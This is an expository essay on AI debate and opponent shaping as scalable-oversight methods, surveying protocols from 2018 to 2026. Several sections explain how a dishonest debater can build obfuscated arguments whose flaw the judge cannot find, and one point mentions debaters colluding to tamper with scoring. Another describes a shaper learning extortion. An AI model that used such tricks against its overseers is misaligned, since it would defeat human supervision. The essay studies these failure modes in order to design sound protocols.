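# Rationality assumptions in AI debate and opponent shaping

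## How debate and opponent shaping are meant to work

Debate and opponent shaping are two methods in AI safety research that use games to get AI systems to behave well. In debate, two AIs argue about the answer to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides who wins. Training rewards the winner, and the hope is that telling the truth is the best way to win. In opponent shaping, an AI that shares an environment with other learning agents takes into account how they learn and steers what they learn, ideally towards cooperation. The founding papers of both methods appeared in 2017 and 2018, largely from researchers then at OpenAI. Both methods draw on game theory, the mathematics of what self-interested players do when each one's result depends on the others' choices. Game theory usually assumes that players are very good at pursuing their interests, which may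 not be true of trained AI systems.

### Supervising what people cannot check

Developers shape the behaviour of AI systems largely through human judgement, which works better for some tasks than for others. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a human supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. Other tasks, such as steering a robot through a backflip, are too difficult for most people to perform, but they can easily recognise success. A harder case is an answer that comes with an explanation but contains a flaw too subtle for the person to find. A second AI could look for flaws, but the person would then have to judge whether an alleged flaw is real, and a third AI might dispute it, and so on.

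In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, asked how you can supervise a system on a task you cannot do yourself. Human time is also scarce. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) treat it as one of the most expensive resources in training and ask how little of it a judge needs.

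Debate changes what a person has to check. The designer sets up a contest in which each AI gains by exposing the other's mistakes, and the person only has to judge the contest.

Opponent shaping starts from a related problem, which is that nobody can supervise every encounter between agents that share roads or markets. The designer chooses the agents' learning rule, but their circumstances determine the game they play. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) wanted agents whose interests only partly overlap, such as self-driving cars, to learn to cooperate out of self-interest.

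### The game theory both methods use

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In matching pennies, the standard small example, two players each show a coin. The first wins a penny from the second if the coins match, and the second wins a penny from the first if they differ. In a general-sum game, the total payoff can vary, so the players may be able to gain together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and a swap leaves both better off.

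*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game to explain commitment, and the same game is enough to illustrate the other concepts. The row player chooses U or D, the column player chooses L or R, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other players' strategies. If the row player chooses U, the column player's best response is L, which gives the column player a payoff of 1, while R gives 0. If the row player chooses D, the column player's best response is R.

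A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the opponent does. U is dominant for the row player because it yields 1 instead of 0 if the column player chooses L, and 3 instead of 2 if the column player chooses R.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Here the equilibrium is U with L, and each player gets 1.

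A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when one player commits to a strategy first and the other plays its best response. If the row player commits to D and the column player sees this, his best response is R, and she gets 2 instead of 1. Merely announcing D would not work, because he knows she would be tempted to switch back to U. She can do even better by committing to a random mixture of U and D. If she plays D slightly more than half the time, he still prefers R, and her average payoff is just under 2.5.

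The advantage of commitment disappears in zero-sum games. A player in matching pennies who commits to heads loses, and one who commits to a fair coin toss is guaranteed an average of zero, the same as in the Nash equilibrium. Conitzer traces this to John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which implies that the best mixed strategy to commit to is also the Nash equilibrium strategy in every two-player zero-sum game. Debate is zero-sum, so its theory can use equilibria and leave out commitment. Opponent shaping is mostly of interest in general-sum games, where a player can gain by influencing the other player's response.

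### The debate game

The version that Irving and colleagues proposed goes as follows.

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent said the most useful true things.
5. One agent wins and the other loses, and training pushes each to raise its probability of winning.

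After training, the system can stop at the second step and answer without a debate. The debates provide the reward signal for training, and a model that predicts the human verdict can replace the human judge in most of them.

In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which makes Alaska look right. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent resigns because it sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. Alice may not switch to a new answer halfway through. If she abandons Alaska for Hawaii, she should lose, because Bob has shown that her original answer was not the best. This rule would be obtuse in ordinary conversation,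 but it keeps the debate on a single line of argument.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, an agent that lies can expect its opponent to expose it, and honest answers win. *AI safety via debate* also stresses that, unlike in debating contests and courtrooms, neither agent has to take the false side. Both can give the true answer and compete over who supports it better. An agent wins by showing that one of its opponent's points is wrong, even if it doesn't address the others. Human judges may find this unnatural, particularly when the points left unrefuted are emotionally convincing.

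The 2018 experiment was a toy test in which a neural network judge had to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Given six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 88.9%; with four pixels it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these games, the liar had to name a false digit in advance and stick to it. When the liar could adapt the lie during the game, the honest debater won 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Neither debater could misreport a pixel. A search program, not a trained model, picked the debaters' moves, trying 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge. The experiment is therefore evidence about how near-optimal play affects a fallible judge, but little evidence about whether training would produce such play.

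### Why one line of argument can be enough

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and theorists roughly equate this with being feasible. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a polynomial-time algorithm can check, even if finding them is hard. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

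Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H. If H answers questions alone, it handles only the feasible ones. If one AI hands it a solution to check, it handles NP. With two AIs on opposite sides, the answer to a question q is "yes" when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In other words, Alice can choose an opening statement, and then a response to whatever Bob says in each round, so that the judge ends up saying yes. Each extra round lets the game solve harder problems, and if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game covers all of PSPACE. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer.

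A judge can settle such questions after reading a single debate because each debater makes the best available statement for their side at every turn. Suppose that each turn offers ten sensible things to say and that a debate lasts twenty turns. The tree of possible debates then has 10²⁰ branches, and the right verdict depends on all of them, but the judge reads only twenty statements. If Alice's answer were false, some sequence of replies would leave her without a defence, and an optimal Bob would find it. So if Bob plays optimally and still loses, the judge can conclude that he had no winning line anywhere in the tree. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play Go cannot evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end.

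Counting primes shows how the mechanism works. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. She must divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the count for 12–15. She divides that into one in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob disputes 14–15, so Alice has to name a prime there, and she says 15. The judge, who so far has only checked that the parts add up to the whole, now checks this one number and finds that it is 3 × 5. Because the parts must add up, a false total requires a false count for at least one half, and this holds at every division. If Alice had said six, any range Bob disputed would have led to a number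 she was right about. Doubling the range adds only one step, so a count up to 2¹⁰⁰ takes about a hundred steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues later worked out how much of the debate the judge has to read. In their method, cross-examination, Alice writes down every intermediate value of a long computation, and Bob either accepts them all or points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed value and the two values it came from. If the computation is a circuit of s logic gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

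These results concern the judge's effort. The 2018 and 2026 theorems both let the debaters compute anything and assume a judge who never misreads a step. Irving and colleagues call the complexity argument an analogy and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They use it to suggest that a debating system could be limited by its models and their training rather than by supervision.

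### The prisoner's dilemma and the naive learner

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard test for opponent shaping. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). According to *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, the payoffs below are the most common in the literature.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection is dominant because a defector gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. If both players defect, they get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium when the game is played once.

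When the game is repeated, players can reward and punish each other. The best-known strategy in the iterated prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. If each round has a 96% chance of being followed by another, steady cooperation against tit-for-tat earns an average of 75 points over the whole game, permanent defection earns 29, and alternating between defection and cooperation earns about 64. Cooperation is now the best response to tit-for-tat, and two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium. Two permanent defectors are also in equilibrium, and there are infinitely many other equilibria. Which one a pair of AI agents reaches depends on how they learn.

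Most learning algorithms are what Foerster and colleagues call naive learners. A naive learner adjusts its own strategy in whatever direction raises its own reward and treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. In a single round it is easy to see where this leads. If one player cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q, the first player's expected payoff is

3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

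Its slope with respect to p is −(1 + q), which is negative for every value of q. Every learning step therefore lowers p, and by symmetry the other player's steps lower q, until both players always defect.

In the repeated game, the players could in principle learn to reciprocate, but at the start of training each player's next move hardly depends on the other's last move. Cooperating therefore earns nothing in return, and the gradient still favors defection. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners fifty times, and the learners averaged −1.98 per round, where mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection pays −2. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports that learners also end up defecting in a different version of the game.

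Opponent shaping accounts for the other player's learning. A shaping rule estimates the payoff an agent will receive after the other player's next learning step and adjusts the agent's behaviour accordingly. An agent that meets cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection changes which direction of learning raises the other player's payoff. LOLA, the rule in Foerster and colleagues' paper, adds a term for this effect to the ordinary update. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged a payoff of −1.06 and mostly learned something close to tit-for-tat. Shaping resembles the row player's commitment to D in Conitzer's game, except that the other player discovers the commitment by learning against it.

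The shaper maximises its own reward, so it cooperates only when reciprocity earns it the most. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes a more powerful shaper that learned extortion, a strategy under which the victim does best by cooperating while the shaper keeps most of the gain. Opponent shaping has no equivalent of the judge in debate, whose verdict is supposed to track the truth, and whether the result is good for everyone depends on the game and on who is shaping whom.

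### Three meanings of "rational"

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard game theory assumes that each player is rational, knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Not every argument needs all of these assumptions. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma follows from each player's knowledge of its own payoffs. The argument for L in Conitzer's game needs more, since the column player chooses L only because he expects the row player to choose U. *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (Pacuit and Roy, 2025) surveys the field that studies which assumptions such arguments need, and which treats the players' beliefs and their rationality as separate assumptions.

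The word "rational" has at least three meanings in this literature. It can mean playing optimally, which requires finding the best response. It can mean having consistent goals. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A lacks these, so it has no stable aim for a game to reward. "Rational" can also mean updating beliefs correctly, so that new evidence changes an agent's probabilities by the right amount.

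A player can have consistent goals without playing optimally. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. When the players know which round is last, game theory prescribes defection throughout. No later rounds depend on what happens in round 100, so both players defect there, which removes the reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the start. The colleagues did not defect throughout. John Nash, commenting on a draft, pointed out that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves. On his account, the players could have had consistent goals and still fallen short of optimal play.

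Debate and opponent shaping require different kinds of rationality from different players. Debate needs both debaters to play optimally or nearly so and to consistently want to win, and it needs a judge who updates correctly on what they say. Opponent shaping, in its original form, relies on the other player being a naive learner, which in effect holds the false belief that its changing opponent is fixed. The shaper benefits from knowing exactly how this mistake will affect the learner's behavior, so a cleverer opponent could be harder to shape.

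### The assumptions that carry the weight

Five assumptions do most of the work in these arguments.

- The debaters need enough computing power, because even where the honest side can win within a time limit, as in the protocols of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), other questions allow obfuscated arguments, false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate.
- Training has to reach the right equilibrium, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions.
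- The players must have no goal beyond the game's reward, since two debaters who could both gain by tampering with the scoring, a possibility that *AI safety via debate* raises, would have little reason to expose each other.
- The judge must be reliable, and even recent theory such as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns one fixed answer to each question.
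- The learner on the other side must be predictable, because LOLA's forecast of the other player's next step assumes a naive learner and, as *COLA* (2022) points out, is inconsistent with any other kind.

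## Debate when the debaters have limited computing power

The 2018 proof that honesty wins at debate assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting example, Bob had to know which half of the range Alice had miscounted. He can count the primes below 16 himself, but if the range is large enough, no real computer can do the count, and Bob may have to guess. Since 2020, researchers have found several sets of rules that let an honest debater win with roughly the same computing power as a dishonest one, but each works only for certain kinds of argument.

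### False arguments that nobody can pin down

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported a problem from debates between people about physics questions. Dishonest debaters could often construct an obfuscated argument, which contained a fatal error that neither side could locate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such an argument existed for every physics question they were studying.

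In their simplest illustration, a computer discovers that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If n is a prime larger than 2, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Refined versions of the test, such as Miller–Rabin, are fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody knows a similarly fast way to factor such numbers, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this.

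Suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes, is prime. She picks a number X and makes two subclaims, that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and that it has no factor above X. Both debaters can run a primality test, so they know that at least one subclaim is false, but Bob cannot tell which. If he could tell reliably for any X, he could find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a version in which Alice divides the range into q intervals and claims that none contains a factor. At most two of these claims are false. With 1,000 intervals, Bob's chance of picking a false one is at most 1 in 500, and Alice can divide whichever interval he picks again.

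Barnes and Christiano give a general version of the trick, which does not need prime numbers, for defending a false statement F. Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can evaluate and that is about as likely to be true as false. She claims A and also claims that A implies F. If A is false, only the first claim is false, because a false statement logically implies anything. If A is true, only the second claim is false. Bob therefore has about an even chance of disputing the false one. Alice can split both claims again in the same way, which leaves one false claim among four, and after ten splits, one among 1,024.

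The judge cannot reject all obfuscated arguments, because some honest arguments look almost the same. A true conclusion may also rest on a long series of steps that all have to be right, and a dishonest opponent can insist that there is a mistake somewhere but that he cannot find it. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost certainly correct if it is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano concede that the factoring example would probably not fool anyone, since a proof that a primality test works is visibly easier to check than a claim about factors. They saw no such difference in the physics debates. They wrote out less than half of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 steps. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step. An expert might sense that an opponent's argument was suspicious,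 but an intuition built up from many examples is hard to convey to a judge.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, debate can support only conclusions that this debater can verify. This lowers the complexity class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to MA, a version of NP in which the checker may use randomness and occasionally err. They thought one could still trust an argument that is short enough to check in full, or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are. Later protocols have tried to use both kinds of argument.

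### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* relies on checking arguments in full. "Doubly efficient" means the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less. The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power. If the right answer is "yes", Alice must be able to convince the judge with a probability clearly above one half against every opponent. If the right answer is "no", Bob must be able to keep that probability clearly below one half.

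The basic protocol is the cross-examination described earlier, where the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. If a person could verify the answer in T steps, then under the theorem the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant however large T becomes. Obfuscation does not help a dishonest Alice here because she has to write out every step, and Bob can go through them all and predict what a person would say about each.

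People's judgements sometimes differ, so a second protocol uses probabilities. In the paper's example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on caffeine and learning that leaves out any study with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves one out and estimates that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

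Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long task. The theorem therefore requires that if the probability of every individual judgement changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ, for some fixed K. The number of ratings needed is proportional to K². For an arbitrary task, K can be about as large as T, but the protocol saves work only if K grows more slowly than √T. Even with K = 1, the protocol as written needs about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though the theorem is about how the work grows rather than its absolute amount.

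The main drawback is that someone has to produce the whole argument in a form a person could check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* points out that for a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An AI system may also have found its answer by a short route that no person can follow, and a version that people can follow may be too long to write. The 2018 protocol avoided this problem because the debaters had to expand only one branch of the argument.

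### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate also expands only one branch, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Bob, the estimator, gives his probability for each subclaim, and Alice, the prover, has to show that his probabilities are wrong. The July 2026 version has these steps.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
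3. She breaks the claim into q subclaims, which settle it according to a rule fixed in advance.
4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
5. A random draw from Bob's probabilities picks one combination, and the rule turns it into a verdict on the current claim. Alice gains if the verdict departs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it departs in the other direction.
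6. Alice chooses a subclaim, and steps 2 to 5 repeat for it. Bob has to stand by the probability he has just given it.
7. At the lowest level, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

Alice's reward in round k is

rᵏ · a · (v − p),

where p is Bob's earlier probability, v is 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 if it is "false", and a is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob's reward is the negative of hers. The rounds count down from d to 0 and r is less than 1, so later rounds carry more weight. Alice also gets a small payment at the start, worth rᵈ⁺¹, if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer.

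Suppose Alice is defending a true claim and Bob gives it a probability of 0.3. She says this is too low. If Bob then gives the claim's subclaims probabilities that imply 0.8 for the claim, he has contradicted himself, and Alice gains 0.5 on average, times the weight of the round. He can avoid this by choosing probabilities that still imply 0.3, but then he must be wrong about at least one subclaim. Alice picks the subclaim he is most wrong about and continues. Eventually Bob contradicts himself or a human judge contradicts him. Later rounds have more weight, so Alice gains more at that point than she lost earlier.

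Now suppose Alice's claim is false. She offers 100 subclaims, all of which would have to be true, and neither debater can tell which one is false. Bob says that the main claim is certainly false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each subclaim a 99% probability of being true. These probabilities are consistent with his verdict on the main claim, so Alice gains nothing by comparing the two. She can pick a subclaim and say 99% is too low, but then she wins 0.01 points if it is true and loses 0.99 points if it is false. Her average gain is zero, so Bob can defend his verdict without knowing which subclaim is false.

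### Why the argument has to be stable

A dishonest Bob can use the same defence against a true claim. If Alice honestly offers 100 correct steps that all have to hold, he can again say that one of them is wrong and give each a probability of 99%. Alice knows that every step is right, but she can show only that each of his estimates is off by one percentage point. Barnes and Christiano noticed this symmetry between honest and obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate does not distinguish between them, and Alice can expect to lose with either, so she has to find a more robust argument.

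The sturdier arguments are those with enough stability, which means that small errors about the subclaims seldom change the truth of the main claim. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims, and let z′ be a random set of answers in which each one is wrong with a probability of at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

P[rule(z′) ≠ rule(z)] ≤ ρ · ε.

If 100 subclaims are all true and all necessary, ρ is 100, because an error rate of 1% for each can make the conclusion wrong every time. If the conclusion requires support from only a majority of studies and two thirds support it, ρ is 4. The rewards use r = 1/ρ so that the weights grow fast enough to compensate for how much a large error about the main claim can shrink when spread over the subclaims.

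Debate needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe. If Alice has no stable argument for a true claim, she may lose, and the system then fails to confirm something true. If her claim is false, Bob has a good reply whether or not her argument is stable. Alice needs only one stable argument for a true claim, even if many others are unstable. The paper expects stable arguments to be common in empirical science and law, where conclusions tend to rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable because every step has to hold. The paper suggests that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

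The July 2026 version also corrects an error in the main theorem of the first preprint. The error came from defining stability with conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is wrong given the answers to others. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall chance of being wrong. These can differ greatly, as in Bob's defence above, where each of his 100 subclaims has a 99% chance of being true, but if the first 99 are true, the last is certainly false. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the paper as authors.

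### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness applies when Alice is honest. Suppose she can correctly answer the question and all its subclaims in at least a fraction 1 − γ of cases, and her argument is ρ-stable in at least a fraction 1 − γ of cases. Then in at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of cases, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, however much computing power Bob has.

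Soundness is about an honest Bob. For every strategy that Alice might use, he has one that keeps her average payoff to at most

P[Alice is right]/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that he can shrink by computing more. If Alice is right 80% of the time, Bob can hold her to about 80% of what a fully honest Alice would earn. She therefore does better by being right more often. The guarantee is about averages over many questions, and the payoff in a single debate is only an imperfect sign of who was right.

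To hold Alice to this limit, Bob must give probabilities that she cannot distinguish from the truth. The proof starts with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. Whenever a test that Alice has the computing power to run can detect a difference from the correct answers, the proof adjusts the probabilities to remove that difference. The number of adjustments depends on q and the precision required, but not on how difficult the subclaims are. However, each adjustment uses the correct answers, which might take exponential time to compute. So the theorem shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but the proof gives no practical way to construct him, and training would have to find him by other means.

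The paper describes Bob's computing needs as comparable to Alice's. This is a fair description of how his needs grow as the subclaims get harder, but the fixed factors can be very large. One is 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. It equals 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. Another is 1/η².

Under a second theorem, Alice answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε (95% for ε = 1%) if both players are close enough to a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader. The conditions are demanding. Alice must be able to answer all the subclaims, and her argument must be stable, but each condition may fail in a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of cases. With the same ε, ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, that allows one exception in 25,600 questions. Both players' payoffs must also be within 1/25,600 of the best they could get. The theorem sets η to the same value, which makes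 the factor 1/η² about 655 million.

This zero-sum game needs a Stackelberg equilibrium, with Alice committing first, because the proof fixes one strategy for Alice and then builds Bob's strategy from it by playing Alice against herself. According to Conitzer, committing first makes no difference in zero-sum games, but that result assumes that players can mix their strategies freely. For training, the paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice always learns against an opponent who has nearly adapted to her current strategy.

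### Making honesty a dominant strategy

In October 2026 Li, Xun, Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. It handles the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, but Bob does not have to estimate any probabilities.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. If the agreed rule does not turn these answers into her claim, she loses.
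3. Bob checks whether her argument is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. If it is, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.
5. At the lowest level, the judge checks the one claim that remains. Alice wins if she was right about it.

In the paper's example, the judge would accept a statistical assumption if most of the published papers in a field were correct and supported it. Alice says that two thirds of the papers meet this standard. If at most half do, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she cites. Bob then has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a wrongly counted paper when he picks one of hers at random. Ten independent picks would find at least one with a probability of about 94%.

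Suppose Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single bad paper among the 50 would now overturn her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules let Bob win without checking them all, by showing that her claim is too sensitive. An honest Alice with a majority of one paper would lose in the same way, so she would need a different argument.

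The measure of sensitivity is a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity. Take every set of subclaims that would change the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them, and call each of these a sensitive block. Give each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight:

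ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 within every sensitive block.

Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she is wrong about form a sensitive block, so their combined weight is at least 1 out of a total of ρ, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example with two thirds of the papers, ρ is 4, and in the example with 50 out of 99, it is 50. The same number measures stability in prover-estimator debate. Bob can calculate ρ from Alice's stated answers and the agreed rule, without knowing whether any of them are correct.

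If Alice's answer is wrong, she loses a debate of d levels with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. An honest Alice who meets the conditions never loses, so the debaters can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses even once. The number of repetitions needed is proportional to ρᵈ, while checking every branch of the argument takes qᵈ checks. With 99 subclaims at each step, three levels and ρ = 4, ρᵈ is 64 and qᵈ is 970,299. A single debate may have only a 1 in 64 chance of catching a wrong answer, so it takes about 290 repetitions to be 99% sure of catching it. Designers can accept more delicate arguments by raising the limit on ρ, but the number of repetitions rises quickly. With three levels, a limit of 50 would raise ρᵈ to 125,000.

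The new protocol gives a stronger guarantee. In prover-estimator debate, every dishonest strategy has a reply that works, but the reply may differ for each strategy and Bob has to discover it. In the new protocol, Bob can follow the same instructions against every opponent. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both players, and the guarantee applies to each question separately instead of on average. "Dominant" is slightly loose here, since a Bob who knew where the lie was could catch it sooner than one who picks at random, but with enough repetitions either Bob would win almost every time. According to the paper, dominant strategies should also be easier to reach in training than Stackelberg equilibria.

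| Protocol | What an honest Bob has to do | Arguments it can handle | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Find the false subclaim | Any that break down into steps the judge can check | Honesty wins if the debaters have unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Check every written step | Those short enough to write out in full | The honest side wins against any opponent |
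| Prover-estimator debate | Give probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth | Stable ones | Correct on most questions at a Stackelberg equilibrium |
| The October 2026 protocol | Check the sensitivity and pick at random | Stable ones | Honesty is a dominant strategy on each question |

### Limits on any better protocol

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. They treat the judge and an honest Bob as a single checker who can see the whole structure of Alice's argument and ask a limited number of questions about human judgements. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who asks few questions will almost certainly overlook some set of answers that would reverse the conclusion. To be right at least 90% of the time whether the claim is true or false, the checker has to ask at least 0.8 × ρᵈ questions, where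 d is the number of levels in the argument. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 52 questions. The work required by the new protocol grows at the same rate.

The result assumes that human judgement is a black box, so the only way to learn what the judge thinks about a question is to ask. It also assumes that the questions at the lowest level are all different, because otherwise one answer could settle many of them. The count of questions includes those that Bob answers himself by predicting the judge's response. Doubly-efficient debate therefore does not contradict the result, because although the judge checks only one step, Bob has to examine all the others.

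Other areas of complexity theory have much stronger methods for cases where the checker has the code of the computation. Nobody has the code for human judgement, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods would carry over. They see more promise in using Bob's own knowledge. In their protocol, he picks a subclaim at random even when he could work out which one is false, and they leave open whether a better protocol could use that ability.

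If debate can efficiently handle only stable arguments, we can ask whether those arguments need a debate at all. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that two AI systems will have equal abilities or that one of them will be truthful, so they use a single AI that has to prove its answer to the judge. They assume that the result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the human judgements are wrong. The AI commits to all its answers in advance, and the judge spot-checks a few of them. Their most efficient protocol needs a number of checks proportional to 1/ε, but it is secure only against cheaters with limited computing power. Their approach also requires an exact description of the whole computation in advance, whereas a debater can decide how to break down a claim during the debate.

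If an argument's conclusion depends on every judgement being right, a judge with only one AI has to check them all. Doubly-efficient debate can handle these delicate arguments because the second debater, Bob, finds the faulty step. A second debater is therefore most clearly valuable for delicate arguments that are short enough to write out in full.

### What the proofs still assume

Both protocols for stable arguments need a rule for combining subclaims, and everyone must accept that rule before the debate starts. The rule has to give the right conclusion whenever the subclaims are right, and the judge has to be able to see that it does. "Believe what most of the correct papers support" is a simple rule, but whether it gives the right conclusion depends on the field. If researchers have published only their positive results, Alice could be right about every paper and still reach the wrong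 conclusion, and nothing in the debate would reveal the error.

The October 2026 theorem also requires an honest Alice to be able to solve every subclaim in her argument, not just the main question, and prover-estimator debate has a similar condition. Barnes and Christiano had already found that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to give an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. An AI system that has learned to recognise good answers from a large amount of data could be in the same position. These protocols protect the judge from any false claims such a system makes, but they do not help the system show that its correct answers are correct.

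Finally, the judge has to be right about the claim that remains at the end. In the October 2026 protocol, Alice has to win every repetition, so one mistaken verdict is enough to defeat a true claim. Mistakes can also cause problems during training, when the debaters are still learning what the judge will accept. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the debaters may be unable to find a winning strategy even when one exists, and prove that a few wrong verdicts can lead to far more wrong answers.

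## Whether training finds the honest strategy

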